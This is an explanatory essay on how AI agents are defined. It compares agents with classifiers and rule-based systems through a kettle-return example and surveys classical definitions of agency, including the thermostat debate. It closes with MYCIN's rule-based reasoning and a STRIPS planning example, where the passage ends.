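# What counts as an AI agent: planning under underspecified goals, compared with rule-based systems and classifiers

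## What separates an agent from a classifier or a set of rules

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions within some environment to reach a goal. The term covers self-driving cars, many robots and, more recently, language models that can search the web, edit files or send emails on a user's behalf. Writers usually contrast agents with two simpler kinds of software. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, as a spam filter does, and a rule-based system follows if-then instructions that people wrote in advance. An agent, on this account, works out its own steps towards a goal and revises them when something unexpected happens.

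There is little agreement beyond that rough contrast. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agents in use, notes that the field has no widely accepted definition, and it neither adopts an existing one nor proposes its own. Even the word "chooses" needs some care. The catalogue's successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), treats such verbs as shorthand for computational processes and makes no claim about intention or consciousness. It remains an open question which processes justify using these verbs.

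### What depends on the definition

Laws and standards have begun to apply to "agents" by name, so someone has to decide which systems count as agents. In September 2026, US House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the bill calls on companies to keep a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents". A company that runs forty automated processes would have to decide which ones belong on the list. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act raises the same problem because it would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (CBS News).

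A definition of an agent can be too wide or too narrow. If it covers every script that sends an email, the inventory of agents becomes too long to use. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of legal definitions that finds no widely adopted, binding one for "agentic AI", warns against defining the term too narrowly. If regulators reserved it for the higher levels of autonomy, Levels 4 and 5, they would create a safe harbour for Level 3 systems, in which a single model plans and carries out several steps but does not persist. Those systems already have the tools and the repeated cycle of action that create the risk.

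*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from NIST, the US federal standards agency, asks for advice only on systems whose actions make lasting changes outside the system. It excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously.

### The basic terms

Let $x$ be an input, such as the text of a customer's message. A classifier computes $y = f(x)$, where $y$ is one label from a fixed set, and then stops. Developers usually obtain $f$ by training, in which a program adjusts $f$ until it reproduces the labels that people gave to many examples. The label does not affect which message the classifier receives next.

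A rule-based system consists of rules of the form "if $C(x)$ holds, do $a$". People write both the condition $C$ and the action $a$ in advance.

An agent needs a notion of time. By step $t$ it has received the observations $o_1, o_2, \dots, o_t$, and it selects an action

$$a_t = \pi(o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

The agent's policy is the function $\pi$, which maps the history of observations to an action. The action changes something in the environment, which is whatever the system observes and can change through its actions. For a shop's returns system, this includes the customer's messages, the order records, the payment system and the courier's booking page. The changed environment then supplies the next observation, $o_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. A plan is a sequence or structure of steps that a system selects because it predicts, by calculation, that they will reach a goal.

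This notation separates agents from classifiers fairly cleanly but hardly separates them from rule-based systems, because it doesn't require a plan and $\pi$ can be a list of if-then statements. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) likewise describes the simplest artificial agent as having sensors that bring in information, a decision process that picks an action and "may be entirely reflexive", and actuators that carry the action out. A definition that excludes rule-based programs therefore needs another condition.

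*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes agents from other systems by where their policy comes from. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a desired state, applies a known sequence of corrections when the cluster drifts. It works without supervision, but a developer fixed its policy in advance, and Foster calls this policy execution. A present-day language-model agent receives a goal in ordinary words and generates a new course of action, using tools whose useful combinations nobody listed for it. Foster calls this policy generation and counts only systems that do it as agents.

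Foster raises two obvious objections. The first is that a trained language model is a fixed mathematical function while it runs, so its behaviour is in one sense as settled as the operator's. Foster answers that no designer had to enumerate the behaviours or supply a model of the particular task. The second is that planning programs have built their own sequences of steps for decades. Engineers first had to give those programs a formal description of every available action and its effects, whereas the newer systems must find out during the task what a tool does and whether the result is reversible. Foster therefore describes a continuum, from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended generation, and keeps the word "agent" for the last of these.

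A system's position on that continuum affects how people can test it. Engineers can inspect a fixed policy before release, even if the behaviour it produces is complicated. If the system generates its policy during the task, the policy doesn't exist before release, so engineers have to examine the process that generates it.

### Five ways to handle a return

*AI Agents* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), illustrates the idea with customer service. Generative AI answers a question about an order, while an agent could process the return or exchange. The five systems below develop that example. In each, a customer has written to an online shop: "The kettle I ordered arrived with a cracked lid. Can you help?"

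1. A classifier attaches one of a fixed set of labels to the message, such as "return", "late delivery" or "other". A member of staff does the rest.
2. A rule-based program issues a return label for the parcel if the order is less than thirty days old and the item is on the list of returnable goods.
3. A chatbot, built on a language model, explains the returns policy and answers follow-up questions. It has no access to orders or payments.
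4. A fixed workflow uses a language model at set points. The model extracts the order number and the complaint, ordinary code checks them against the policy, the model drafts a reply, and the code sends it with a return label. The developer chose the order of these steps, and it never varies.
5. A language model has tools, meaning functions outside the model that it can call: order lookup, refunds, replacements, courier booking, email. Its instruction is "sort this out for the customer". Nobody has fixed which tools it should use, or in what order.

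The first system is the easy case, though "classifier" describes what a system does rather than how it is built, so a language model that only labels messages is a classifier too. Classifiers can also be components of larger systems. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers by the AI company Anthropic, describes routing, in which a classifier sends refund requests down one path and technical questions down another.

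The definitions already differ on the second system. It counts as an agent under Benthall and Clark's loop of sensing and acting, because it takes in information about an order and acts on the world. It fails Foster's condition for the same reason as the Kubernetes operator.

Most recent definitions exclude chatbots because they only talk. *Agent Security RFI* describes a pure chatbot as a system that takes a message and returns a response, with no tools, memory or outside interactions. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), written for small and medium-sized companies, leaves out "simple chat interfaces that only answer questions". But a long tradition defines an agent as something that maximises a reward over time, and Benthall and Clark point out that chatbots already meet that definition because developers train them on users' approval and disapproval. That definition depends on how a system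 was trained, whereas the recent ones depend on what the finished product can interact with.

The fourth system, the fixed workflow, is the one most likely to cause trouble in an inventory. Anthropic divides what it calls "agentic systems" into workflows, where code written in advance directs the model, and agents, where the model directs its own process and use of tools. By that test the fixed workflow is agentic but is not an agent. The catalogue that Staufer and colleagues compiled includes 13 business platforms among its 30 entries, typically workflow builders with "agentic actions within nodes", but its criteria require that a system can choose its tools, which this workflow cannot do. If the developer let the model at step three decide whether to search old emails, phone the courier or offer a voucher, the classification could change even though the diagram of the workflow would look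 the same.

Nearly everyone would call the fifth system an agent, but it might not appear on a list of agents. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30. To qualify, a system had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, work from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, and have write access to a computer. It also had to meet criteria for public importance and practicality, and one of the practicality criteria excludes products for a single domain. A model that handles only returns would not meet that criterion, however well it planned. The exclusion is reasonable for a catalogue of influential general-purpose products, though it would be a strange choice for a safety inspector.

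### Three meanings of "underspecified"

Much of the literature says that agents deal with something "underspecified", and the word has at least three meanings.

A goal can be underspecified because it leaves open how to achieve it. Suppose the shop gives the fifth system a fuller instruction to refund the full price of this order to the original card and arrange for a courier to collect the kettle by Friday. This instruction defines success but leaves out the steps, such as finding the order, checking the card, booking the courier, and trying another courier if the first has no slot before Friday.

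The goal itself can also be open. "Sort this out for the customer" leaves out part of what would count as success. The customer may want a refund, a new kettle or only a new lid, and the shop may not want to pay for the return of a kettle that costs less than the courier. The system has to fill these gaps by guessing or asking. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework that grades the capabilities of agents, treats this as a separate skill. At one tier, an agent recognises that "book a flight" is not yet a valid goal, and at the next it questions the user until it has the route, time, airline and ticket class. An open goal also makes the system harder to test. With the refund instruction, a tester can compare the final state of the account with what the shop asked for. With "sort this out", one attempt may end in a refund and another in a replacement, and the tester can't rank them from the instruction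 alone.

The third meaning comes from machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, the examples kept back from training to check the result. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment in which the researchers trained fifty image classifiers on the same data by the same procedure. They changed only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting point and the order of the examples. The fifty classifiers performed almost equally well on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but their scores varied by orders of magnitude more on some tests that used pixelated or blurred versions of the photographs.

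Text models showed the same weakness. A procedure could produce a model that relied more or less heavily on links between gender and occupation, depending on the seed. Medical images are perhaps the most worrying case, because the seed affected how well a model performed on retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from its training data.

In the returns example, this kind of underspecification affects the first system, the plain classifier. Suppose two copies differ only in their random seed and label the held-out messages equally well, but one relies mainly on the word "return" and the other on descriptions of damage. When the shop launches a phone app and customers start writing only "lid cracked!!", the two copies disagree. Neither copy was given a vague goal or has any steps to choose, so this underspecification is not a sign of agency.

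Underspecification in training resembles an open goal. D'Amour and Heller describe it as a gap between the requirements that developers have in mind and those that the training procedure enforces, and a request to "sort this out" also leaves requirements unstated. An agent with an open goal can ask the customer what they want, but in training, accidents such as the choice of random seed fill the gap, and the developer may not notice until the model is in use. The language model inside the fifth system was also produced by a training procedure, so all three kinds of underspecification can occur together in the kettle example.

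### Which of these the definitions require

In most definitions, an agent is given a goal but not the steps for reaching it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists "underspecification" among the characteristics that increase a system's agency, and explains it as the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal "without a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished". The operator or designer provides the goal. The first AI Agent Index adopted both the term and the explanation. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) refers to "a specified goal" and the absence of a behavioural script. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, as quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), refers to planning for "specified objectives". GAO's wording also leaves the actions undefined,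 but not the goal.

Summaries often treat the goal itself as open. The glossary entry in *What is Agentic AI?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes agents that "can set or interpret goals", and *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems capable of "formulating goals". The term "underspecification" probably contributes to this. A reader who sees it as a heading, without the explanation beneath, will naturally assume that the goal is the vague part. Chan and colleagues even cite 2020 work by D'Amour for the term, although D'Amour uses it in discussing training.

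Some definitions explicitly allow for underspecified goals. Foster says the goal can be "possibly partial", and Staufer and colleagues require an agent to handle under-specified instructions and to work without step-by-step ones. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades the complexity of goals. Its simplest agents pursue a single goal fairly directly, and only far more capable systems interpret "underspecified objectives".

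That ordering seems right, because an open goal is a poor requirement for counting as an agent. If it were required, the fifth system would be an agent when told to "sort this out" and would stop being one when given the detailed refund instruction, even though its model, tools and power to spend the shop's money were the same. The chatbot regularly handles vague questions but cannot issue a refund. A system's ability to find its own means depends largely on how its developers built it, while the openness of its goal also depends on the wording of each request.

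## The thermostat: how broad the classical definitions are

A basic room thermostat has a thermometer and a switch that turns the heater on when the room is colder than the dial setting and off otherwise. It works without supervision, and its actions change the temperature it measures next. But it follows a single if-then rule and has no plan. Researchers have used it as a test case for decades and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

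### Perceiving and acting

The broadest classical definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use similar wording. A thermostat qualifies, with the thermometer as its sensor and the switch as its actuator. ArtInt, an online textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, calls the thermostat an agent, and Roli's slides, *Intelligent agents*, adapted from Russell and Norvig's book, list it alongside humans and robots.

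Russell and Norvig acknowledge that this definition covers even a pocket calculator, which could be viewed as an agent that displays "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =". They add that viewing it this way would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They intend the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent is more demanding. For every sequence of observations, a rational agent selects the action expected to score best on some performance measure, given those observations and its built-in knowledge. Suppose the measure awards a point for each minute that the room stays within a degree of the set temperature. If the heater works quickly, hardly any other rule would beat the thermostat's, so the thermostat is rational or close to it. If the measure also deducts a point each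 time the switch clicks, the same thermostat does badly, because it clicks on and off whenever the room hovers around the set temperature. Their own example is a vacuum cleaner that shuttles between two squares, which is rational if only clean floors affect the score but irrational if each move also loses a point. The vacuum cleaner's program doesn't represent the score, so an agent can be rational in this sense without planning.

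### From reflexes to goals

Planning enters when Russell and Norvig sort agents by their internal design. Home heating can illustrate each type:

- A simple reflex agent acts on its current observation alone, as the basic thermostat does.
- A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of things it cannot currently sense. A heating controller of this type might keep a record that someone opened a window ten minutes ago.
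- A goal-based agent uses its model to predict what its possible actions would lead to, and picks those that reach the goal. The controller might calculate when to start so that the bedroom is at 20 degrees by seven o'clock.
- A utility-based agent can also rank outcomes that all meet the goal, or trade one goal against another, such as half a degree of warmth against the price of electricity at peak times.
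- A learning agent improves its own components using feedback, for instance by measuring how fast the house warms up. Designers can add learning to any of the other four types.

Turning the dial only changes a number inside the thermostat's rule. This lets the owner set a new target without rewriting anything, but it does not make the thermostat goal-based. The thermostat has no model of how heating affects a room and does not compare possible futures. Russell and Norvig treat this kind of reasoning about the future as the fundamental difference between goal-based agents and condition-action rules.

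The classical definitions don't require an agent to plan. They describe an agent's behaviour as a mapping from observations to actions, and a large enough table could hold any such mapping. For chess, the table would need at least $10^{150}$ entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than $10^{80}$ atoms. Planning is one way to produce good behaviour with a program small enough to build.

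### Excluding ordinary programs

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected that Russell and Norvig's wording can cover every program. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then reading input is sensing and printing output is acting. Franklin and Graesser's own definition requires an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, and to sense it and act on it over time. The agent must also pursue its own agenda, which a designer may have given it, and its actions must affect what it senses later.

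Franklin and Graesser's definition excludes a payroll program because the payslips it prints do not normally affect what it reads next, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. They exclude a spell checker that runs on request for the same reasons, but they think one that corrected mistakes as the user typed might well be an agent.

The thermostat counts as an agent under their definition, and they accept this with some embarrassment: "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." It isn't entirely clear that it should count, because they later say that every agent, by their definition, is goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. A thermostat can fairly be described as doing just that.

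Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, make that property a requirement. Their "weak notion" of agency has four parts. Autonomy means that an agent operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means that it interacts with other agents, and possibly humans, through some kind of communication language. Reactivity means that it responds in good time to changes in its environment, and pro-activeness means that it takes the initiative in pursuing goals. A thermostat is autonomous and reactive, but it fails the other two requirements. It has no communication language, and it never takes the initiative, as it would if, for example, it ordered fuel before the tank ran dry. An ordinary payroll program would also fail, although Franklin and Graesser wonder about one with a graphical interface and a primitive communication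 language.

Wooldridge and Jennings's "autonomy" is a weaker requirement than Russell and Norvig's, under which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations. Russell and Norvig's example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and checks inside before bringing it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. The wasp needs no supervision, so it is autonomous in Wooldridge and Jennings's sense, but like a thermostat, it cannot learn that its built-in plan is failing.

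In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) count thermostats as situated and autonomous but not as agents, because thermostats are incapable of flexible action, meaning action that is responsive, pro-active and social. They exclude the control systems of nuclear reactors for the same reason, so complexity alone does not make a system an agent in their sense.

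### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from the observer instead. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. Wooldridge and Jennings use this idea to define an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

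The intentional stance works on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. It also seems to work on Dennett's example of a lectern, which "believes" it is at the centre of the civilised world and stays put because it wants to remain there. Dennett replies that attributing these beliefs to the lectern doesn't help an observer predict anything they couldn't predict already. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

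That answer seems to make agency depend on how clever the observer is. An engineer who understands the thermostat's circuit doesn't need to mention beliefs, and Robert Nozick suggested that sufficiently advanced Martians could likewise predict humans from physics alone. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker orders 500 General Motors shares, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Observers choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

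This explains why the thermostat is such a poor example of an agent. Dennett calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so little about it is specific to heat. He then imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms and clarifies what its internal states are about.

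*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by Bennett, adds a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many different ways, set off by different sensations. A physiological account is unlikely to reveal what those behaviours have in common, but the goal of getting food does. By that reasoning, a goal adds little to an account of the thermostat, since one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

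### Comparing two explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A "device" explanation describes a system directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" explanation describes it by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. Let $M_d$ be the probability that the device explanations, averaged together, give to the outputs that the system actually produced, and let $M_g$ be the same figure for the agent explanations. If the two kinds are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

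$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. The agent explanations assumed that the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons and could make mistakes. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. They also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was difficult enough that even an inefficient path was hard to explain without a goal. Both explanations fitted random movement badly, and the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability of a device.

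Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent. The device description, "if it's too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither has a clear advantage. A purely reactive system can still clearly count as an agent. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. Describing it as a device means listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win at the game of go", fits on one line.

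Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on which explanations the observer considers and how much weight each gets. A more serious weakness is that the test uses only what a system has actually done, so it cannot distinguish a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe from something trying to stop the water.

### Reversing the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the rock as a counterexample to the earlier test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that knew its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably set a different price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

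Their smallest worked example is a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up in the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.30. Now an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, which swaps the two figures. If the mouse has a chance to learn of the change over repeated trials, it starts going left, and this adaptation is the evidence of agency. Moving the cheese once, without warning, would reveal nothing, because the mouse could not have known.

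The method can also identify what the mouse wants. If the experimenter ensures that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice. So the mouse cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

For the thermostat, Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that has started to cool the room. The test then runs as follows:

1. Before the change, the dial is at 20 degrees and the room is at 18. The thermostat switches the heater on, and the room warms up.
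2. The experimenter alters the heater so that running it cools the room.
3. The thermostat then runs for as long as anyone likes, so that its thermometer registers the effect. At 18 degrees it switches the heater on, the room falls to 17, and it leaves the heater on.
4. The experimenter compares the two policies. The rule is still "on when cold", although following it now makes the room colder.

The thermostat has not adapted, so by this account it is not an agent. The answer changes if the test includes the thermostat's designers. If they had known that the heater cooled rooms, they would probably have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

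They say the same of most systems produced by reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not. They think looking for goal-directed behaviour often means including the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. A serious drawback is that, with the designers included, almost anything people make for a purpose would count as an agent, since they would have made it differently in a world where it worked differently.

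The inclusion can still be useful for safety research. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposed recommendation system that aims for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it has no incentive to change the user's opinions. If developers build that model from records of past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommended content will change the predictions and, through training, the recommendations. The trained system would then adapt to its own influence on people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent.

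A language model is harder to classify because its weights are frozen while it runs, but its behaviour depends on everything it has observed so far. If "policy" means the whole mapping from histories to actions, no frozen model can pass the test. But one fixed mapping could also describe a mouse that learns from earlier trials, and the mouse passes because the test compares its rule in earlier and later trials. By the same comparison, a language model that changes course after seeing the results of its actions has adapted. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its concept of functional agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition. The concept concerns how a system behaves, not whether it has experiences.

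### The case for a broad definition

A definition that includes thermostats includes almost anything that senses and acts, and the intentional stance is hardly stricter if it requires only consistency. Wooldridge and Jennings cite work showing that even very simple automata fit it, and they quote Yoav Shoham's description of a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. They worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term. Under the broadest definition, a company compiling the inventory of agents in the Stop Rogue AI Act would have to list its boiler controls.

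Defenders of breadth reply that a general theory needs to start with a wide class. Russell and Norvig can compare a reflex vacuum cleaner with a planning taxi because both are agents in the same sense. They also note that control theory's concept of a controller is identical to AI's concept of an agent. Franklin and Graesser admit that their class is "too large to be useful as is", but they compare their approach to how a mathematician defines a very general kind of space, then adds properties to pick out the spaces worth studying. Adding properties to the definition of an agent can similarly pick out planning agents or learning agents.

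That is a good defence of a textbook, which relies mostly on the added properties to distinguish between systems. Some researchers go further and treat agency as a matter of degree. But the defence doesn't help a legislator who attaches duties to the word "agent" alone.

### The five returns systems

The following are the tests' results for the thermostat and the five ways of handling a cracked kettle, leaving out the people who built them.

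| System | Perceives and acts | Affects what it senses later, over time | Takes the initiative | A goal explains it better than a mechanism | Adapts if its actions have different effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | Tie | No |
| 1. Classifier | Yes, trivially | No | No | Unclear | No |
| 2. Rule-based program | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 3. Chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Perhaps, within a conversation |
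| 4. Fixed workflow | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Model with tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The classifier is an agent only in the sense that the calculator is. Its entry for goals is unclear because two things are true of a trained network. Describing it as a mechanism takes a long time, but "choose the right label" is a short description only if someone can say briefly which labels are right. The rule-based program and the workflow resemble the payroll program because each handles a message and stops, and the return label it issues doesn't normally affect the next message it reads.

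The chatbot does better than the workflow on the classical tests, although the workflow sends out return labels and the chatbot can only produce text. The chatbot's answers influence the customer's next question, which satisfies Franklin and Graesser's test, and Russell and Norvig count displaying text on a screen as an action. Most recent definitions reverse this ranking because their criteria include what a system can change outside the conversation, which the classical tests don't measure.

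The model with tools is the only one of the five that passes the test of initiative, for example by trying another courier when the first has no slot. A tester could apply Kenton and colleagues' test by swapping two of its tools, so that the refund tool sends a replacement and the replacement tool issues a refund. If the model could still see the earlier case, read the confirmation message and switched tools for the next customer, it would have adapted. If it kept calling the refund tool, it would be in the same position as the thermostat with the reversed heater. The tester would have to run the system to find out, preferably on a dummy account, because the first refund call would send out a replacement kettle.

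## Shakey and MYCIN: making a plan compared with applying rules

Two well-documented early systems, MYCIN and Shakey, show how planning differs from applying many rules. A thermostat cannot show this because it has only one rule and no plan. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on treating infections and held its medical knowledge in about 500 if-then rules. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), moved between rooms and pushed boxes. Both systems searched for a way to reach their goals, but only Shakey's software put actions in order by predicting what each one would change.

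### MYCIN's rules

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that a laboratory usually needs one or two days to identify a bacterium. A very ill patient may need an antibiotic before then, so MYCIN's rules had to work with partial evidence. One typical rule, from van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, uses the result of a Gram stain, a dye test that divides bacteria into two groups. In paraphrase, if the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

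The 0.6 is a certainty factor. These run from −1, for a statement that is definitely false, to 1, for one that is definitely true. The medical experts supplied one for each rule, and physicians could attach one to any answer they were unsure of. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes how the program combined them. If a rule has strength $r$ and its conditions have certainties $c_1, \dots, c_n$, its conclusion receives

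$$X = r \times \min(c_1, \dots, c_n).$$

Suppose the physician is certain about the stain (1.0), fairly sure about the shape (0.8) and less sure about the oxygen (0.6). The weakest condition sets the limit, so the rule supports *Bacteroides* with strength 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If another rule supports the same conclusion with strength $Y = 0.5$, the total becomes

$$Z = X + Y(1 - X) = 0.36 + 0.5 \times 0.64 = 0.68.$$

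The extra evidence halves the remaining distance to certainty. Any condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less counts as unmet, so the rule does not apply.

Although certainty factors look like probabilities, they don't behave like them. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that their original definition is inconsistent with the formulas that combine them. MYCIN's developers later accepted, in *Major Lessons from This Work*, that the theoretical justification for certainty factors was flawed. They came to see the numbers as a rough measure of how important it was to act on a conclusion, combining the likelihood of an infection with the danger of leaving it untreated. The imprecision did little harm because small changes to the numbers rarely affected MYCIN's advice.

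### Working backwards from a goal

A program can apply rules in two directions. It can start from the data and draw every conclusion that follows, or it can start from a question and look for rules that would answer it. MYCIN mainly used the second method, called backward chaining.

Every consultation began with a "goal rule". If some organism required treatment, and the program had considered organisms that the cultures might have missed, it was to list the possible drugs and choose the best. Otherwise it was to report that the patient needed no treatment. The program then worked backwards:

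1. To apply the goal rule, it had to establish whether any organism required treatment.
2. One rule stated that organisms causing significant disease require treatment, so it had to establish whether the organism was significant.
3. Another rule stated that an organism from a normally sterile site, such as the blood, is probably significant, so it needed to know where the sample came from.
4. No rule could infer that, so it asked the physician.

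The answers determined what MYCIN asked next. If one condition of a rule failed, the program dropped the rule and skipped any questions needed only for its remaining conditions. Shortliffe describes a reasoning chain that grows during the consultation and is specific to the patient. Nobody had drawn up a decision tree or linked the rules by hand.

A physician could reply "WHY" to any question MYCIN asked and see the rule that had prompted it. Typing "WHY" again displayed the goal behind that rule, and repeating it continued up the chain. MYCIN couldn't answer any other kind of "why." According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Randall Davis, who developed the facility, pointed out that the program had no justifications for its rules and no knowledge about planning.

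### Testing MYCIN against physicians

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

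Eight specialists from other institutions graded all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. This precaution mattered because an earlier evaluation without it had been hard to interpret.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
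|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treating physicians | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating of the ten prescribers, with 52 acceptable ratings to 50 for the best-rated faculty member. A statistical test showed only that the ten were not all equally good. The evaluators also disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the evaluators did, but the other four marked this as unacceptable because they would have added a second drug. The safest conclusion is that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists on these ten cases.

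The test also left out much of a physician's work. Every prescriber started from a finished summary, and the evaluators graded one prescription per case, so the test didn't show what any prescriber would have done if the patient had failed to improve. MYCIN's developers had planned to try it on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978.

### How STRIPS builds a plan

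SRI worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972 (*Shakey the Robot*). Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, searched for a sequence of actions that would turn the present situation into one where the goal was true (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971, *STRIPS*).

STRIPS represents a situation, or state, as a collection of statements in formal logic, such as "the box is in room A". An operator describes a type of action in three parts. Its preconditions are the statements that must be true before the robot can take the action. Its delete list contains the statements that the action makes false, and its add list contains those that it makes true. STRIPS leaves all other statements unchanged, so the programmer doesn't have to write that pushing a box does not change the colour of the walls.

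Suppose a robot and a box are in room A, and the robot has to bring the box to room B. One door connects the rooms. The following three operators are simplified, and one requires an arm for opening doors, which Shakey did not have.

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to *x* | Robot and *x* are in the same room | Robot is next to anything else | Robot is next to *x* |
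| Push box through door | Robot is next to box; both are in A; door is open | Robot and box are in A | Robot and box are in B |
| Open door | Robot is next to door; door is closed | Door is closed | Door is open |

The robot's model of the world includes the statement that the door is open. The goal is "the box is in B", and STRIPS first tries to prove it from the current state. The proof fails, so the program looks for an operator whose add list would supply what is missing. Pushing the box through the door would do so. The robot isn't next to the box yet, so "robot is next to box" becomes a subgoal, and "go to box" would achieve it. The preconditions of "go to box" already hold, which completes a plan with two steps:

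1. Go to the box.
2. Push the box through the door.

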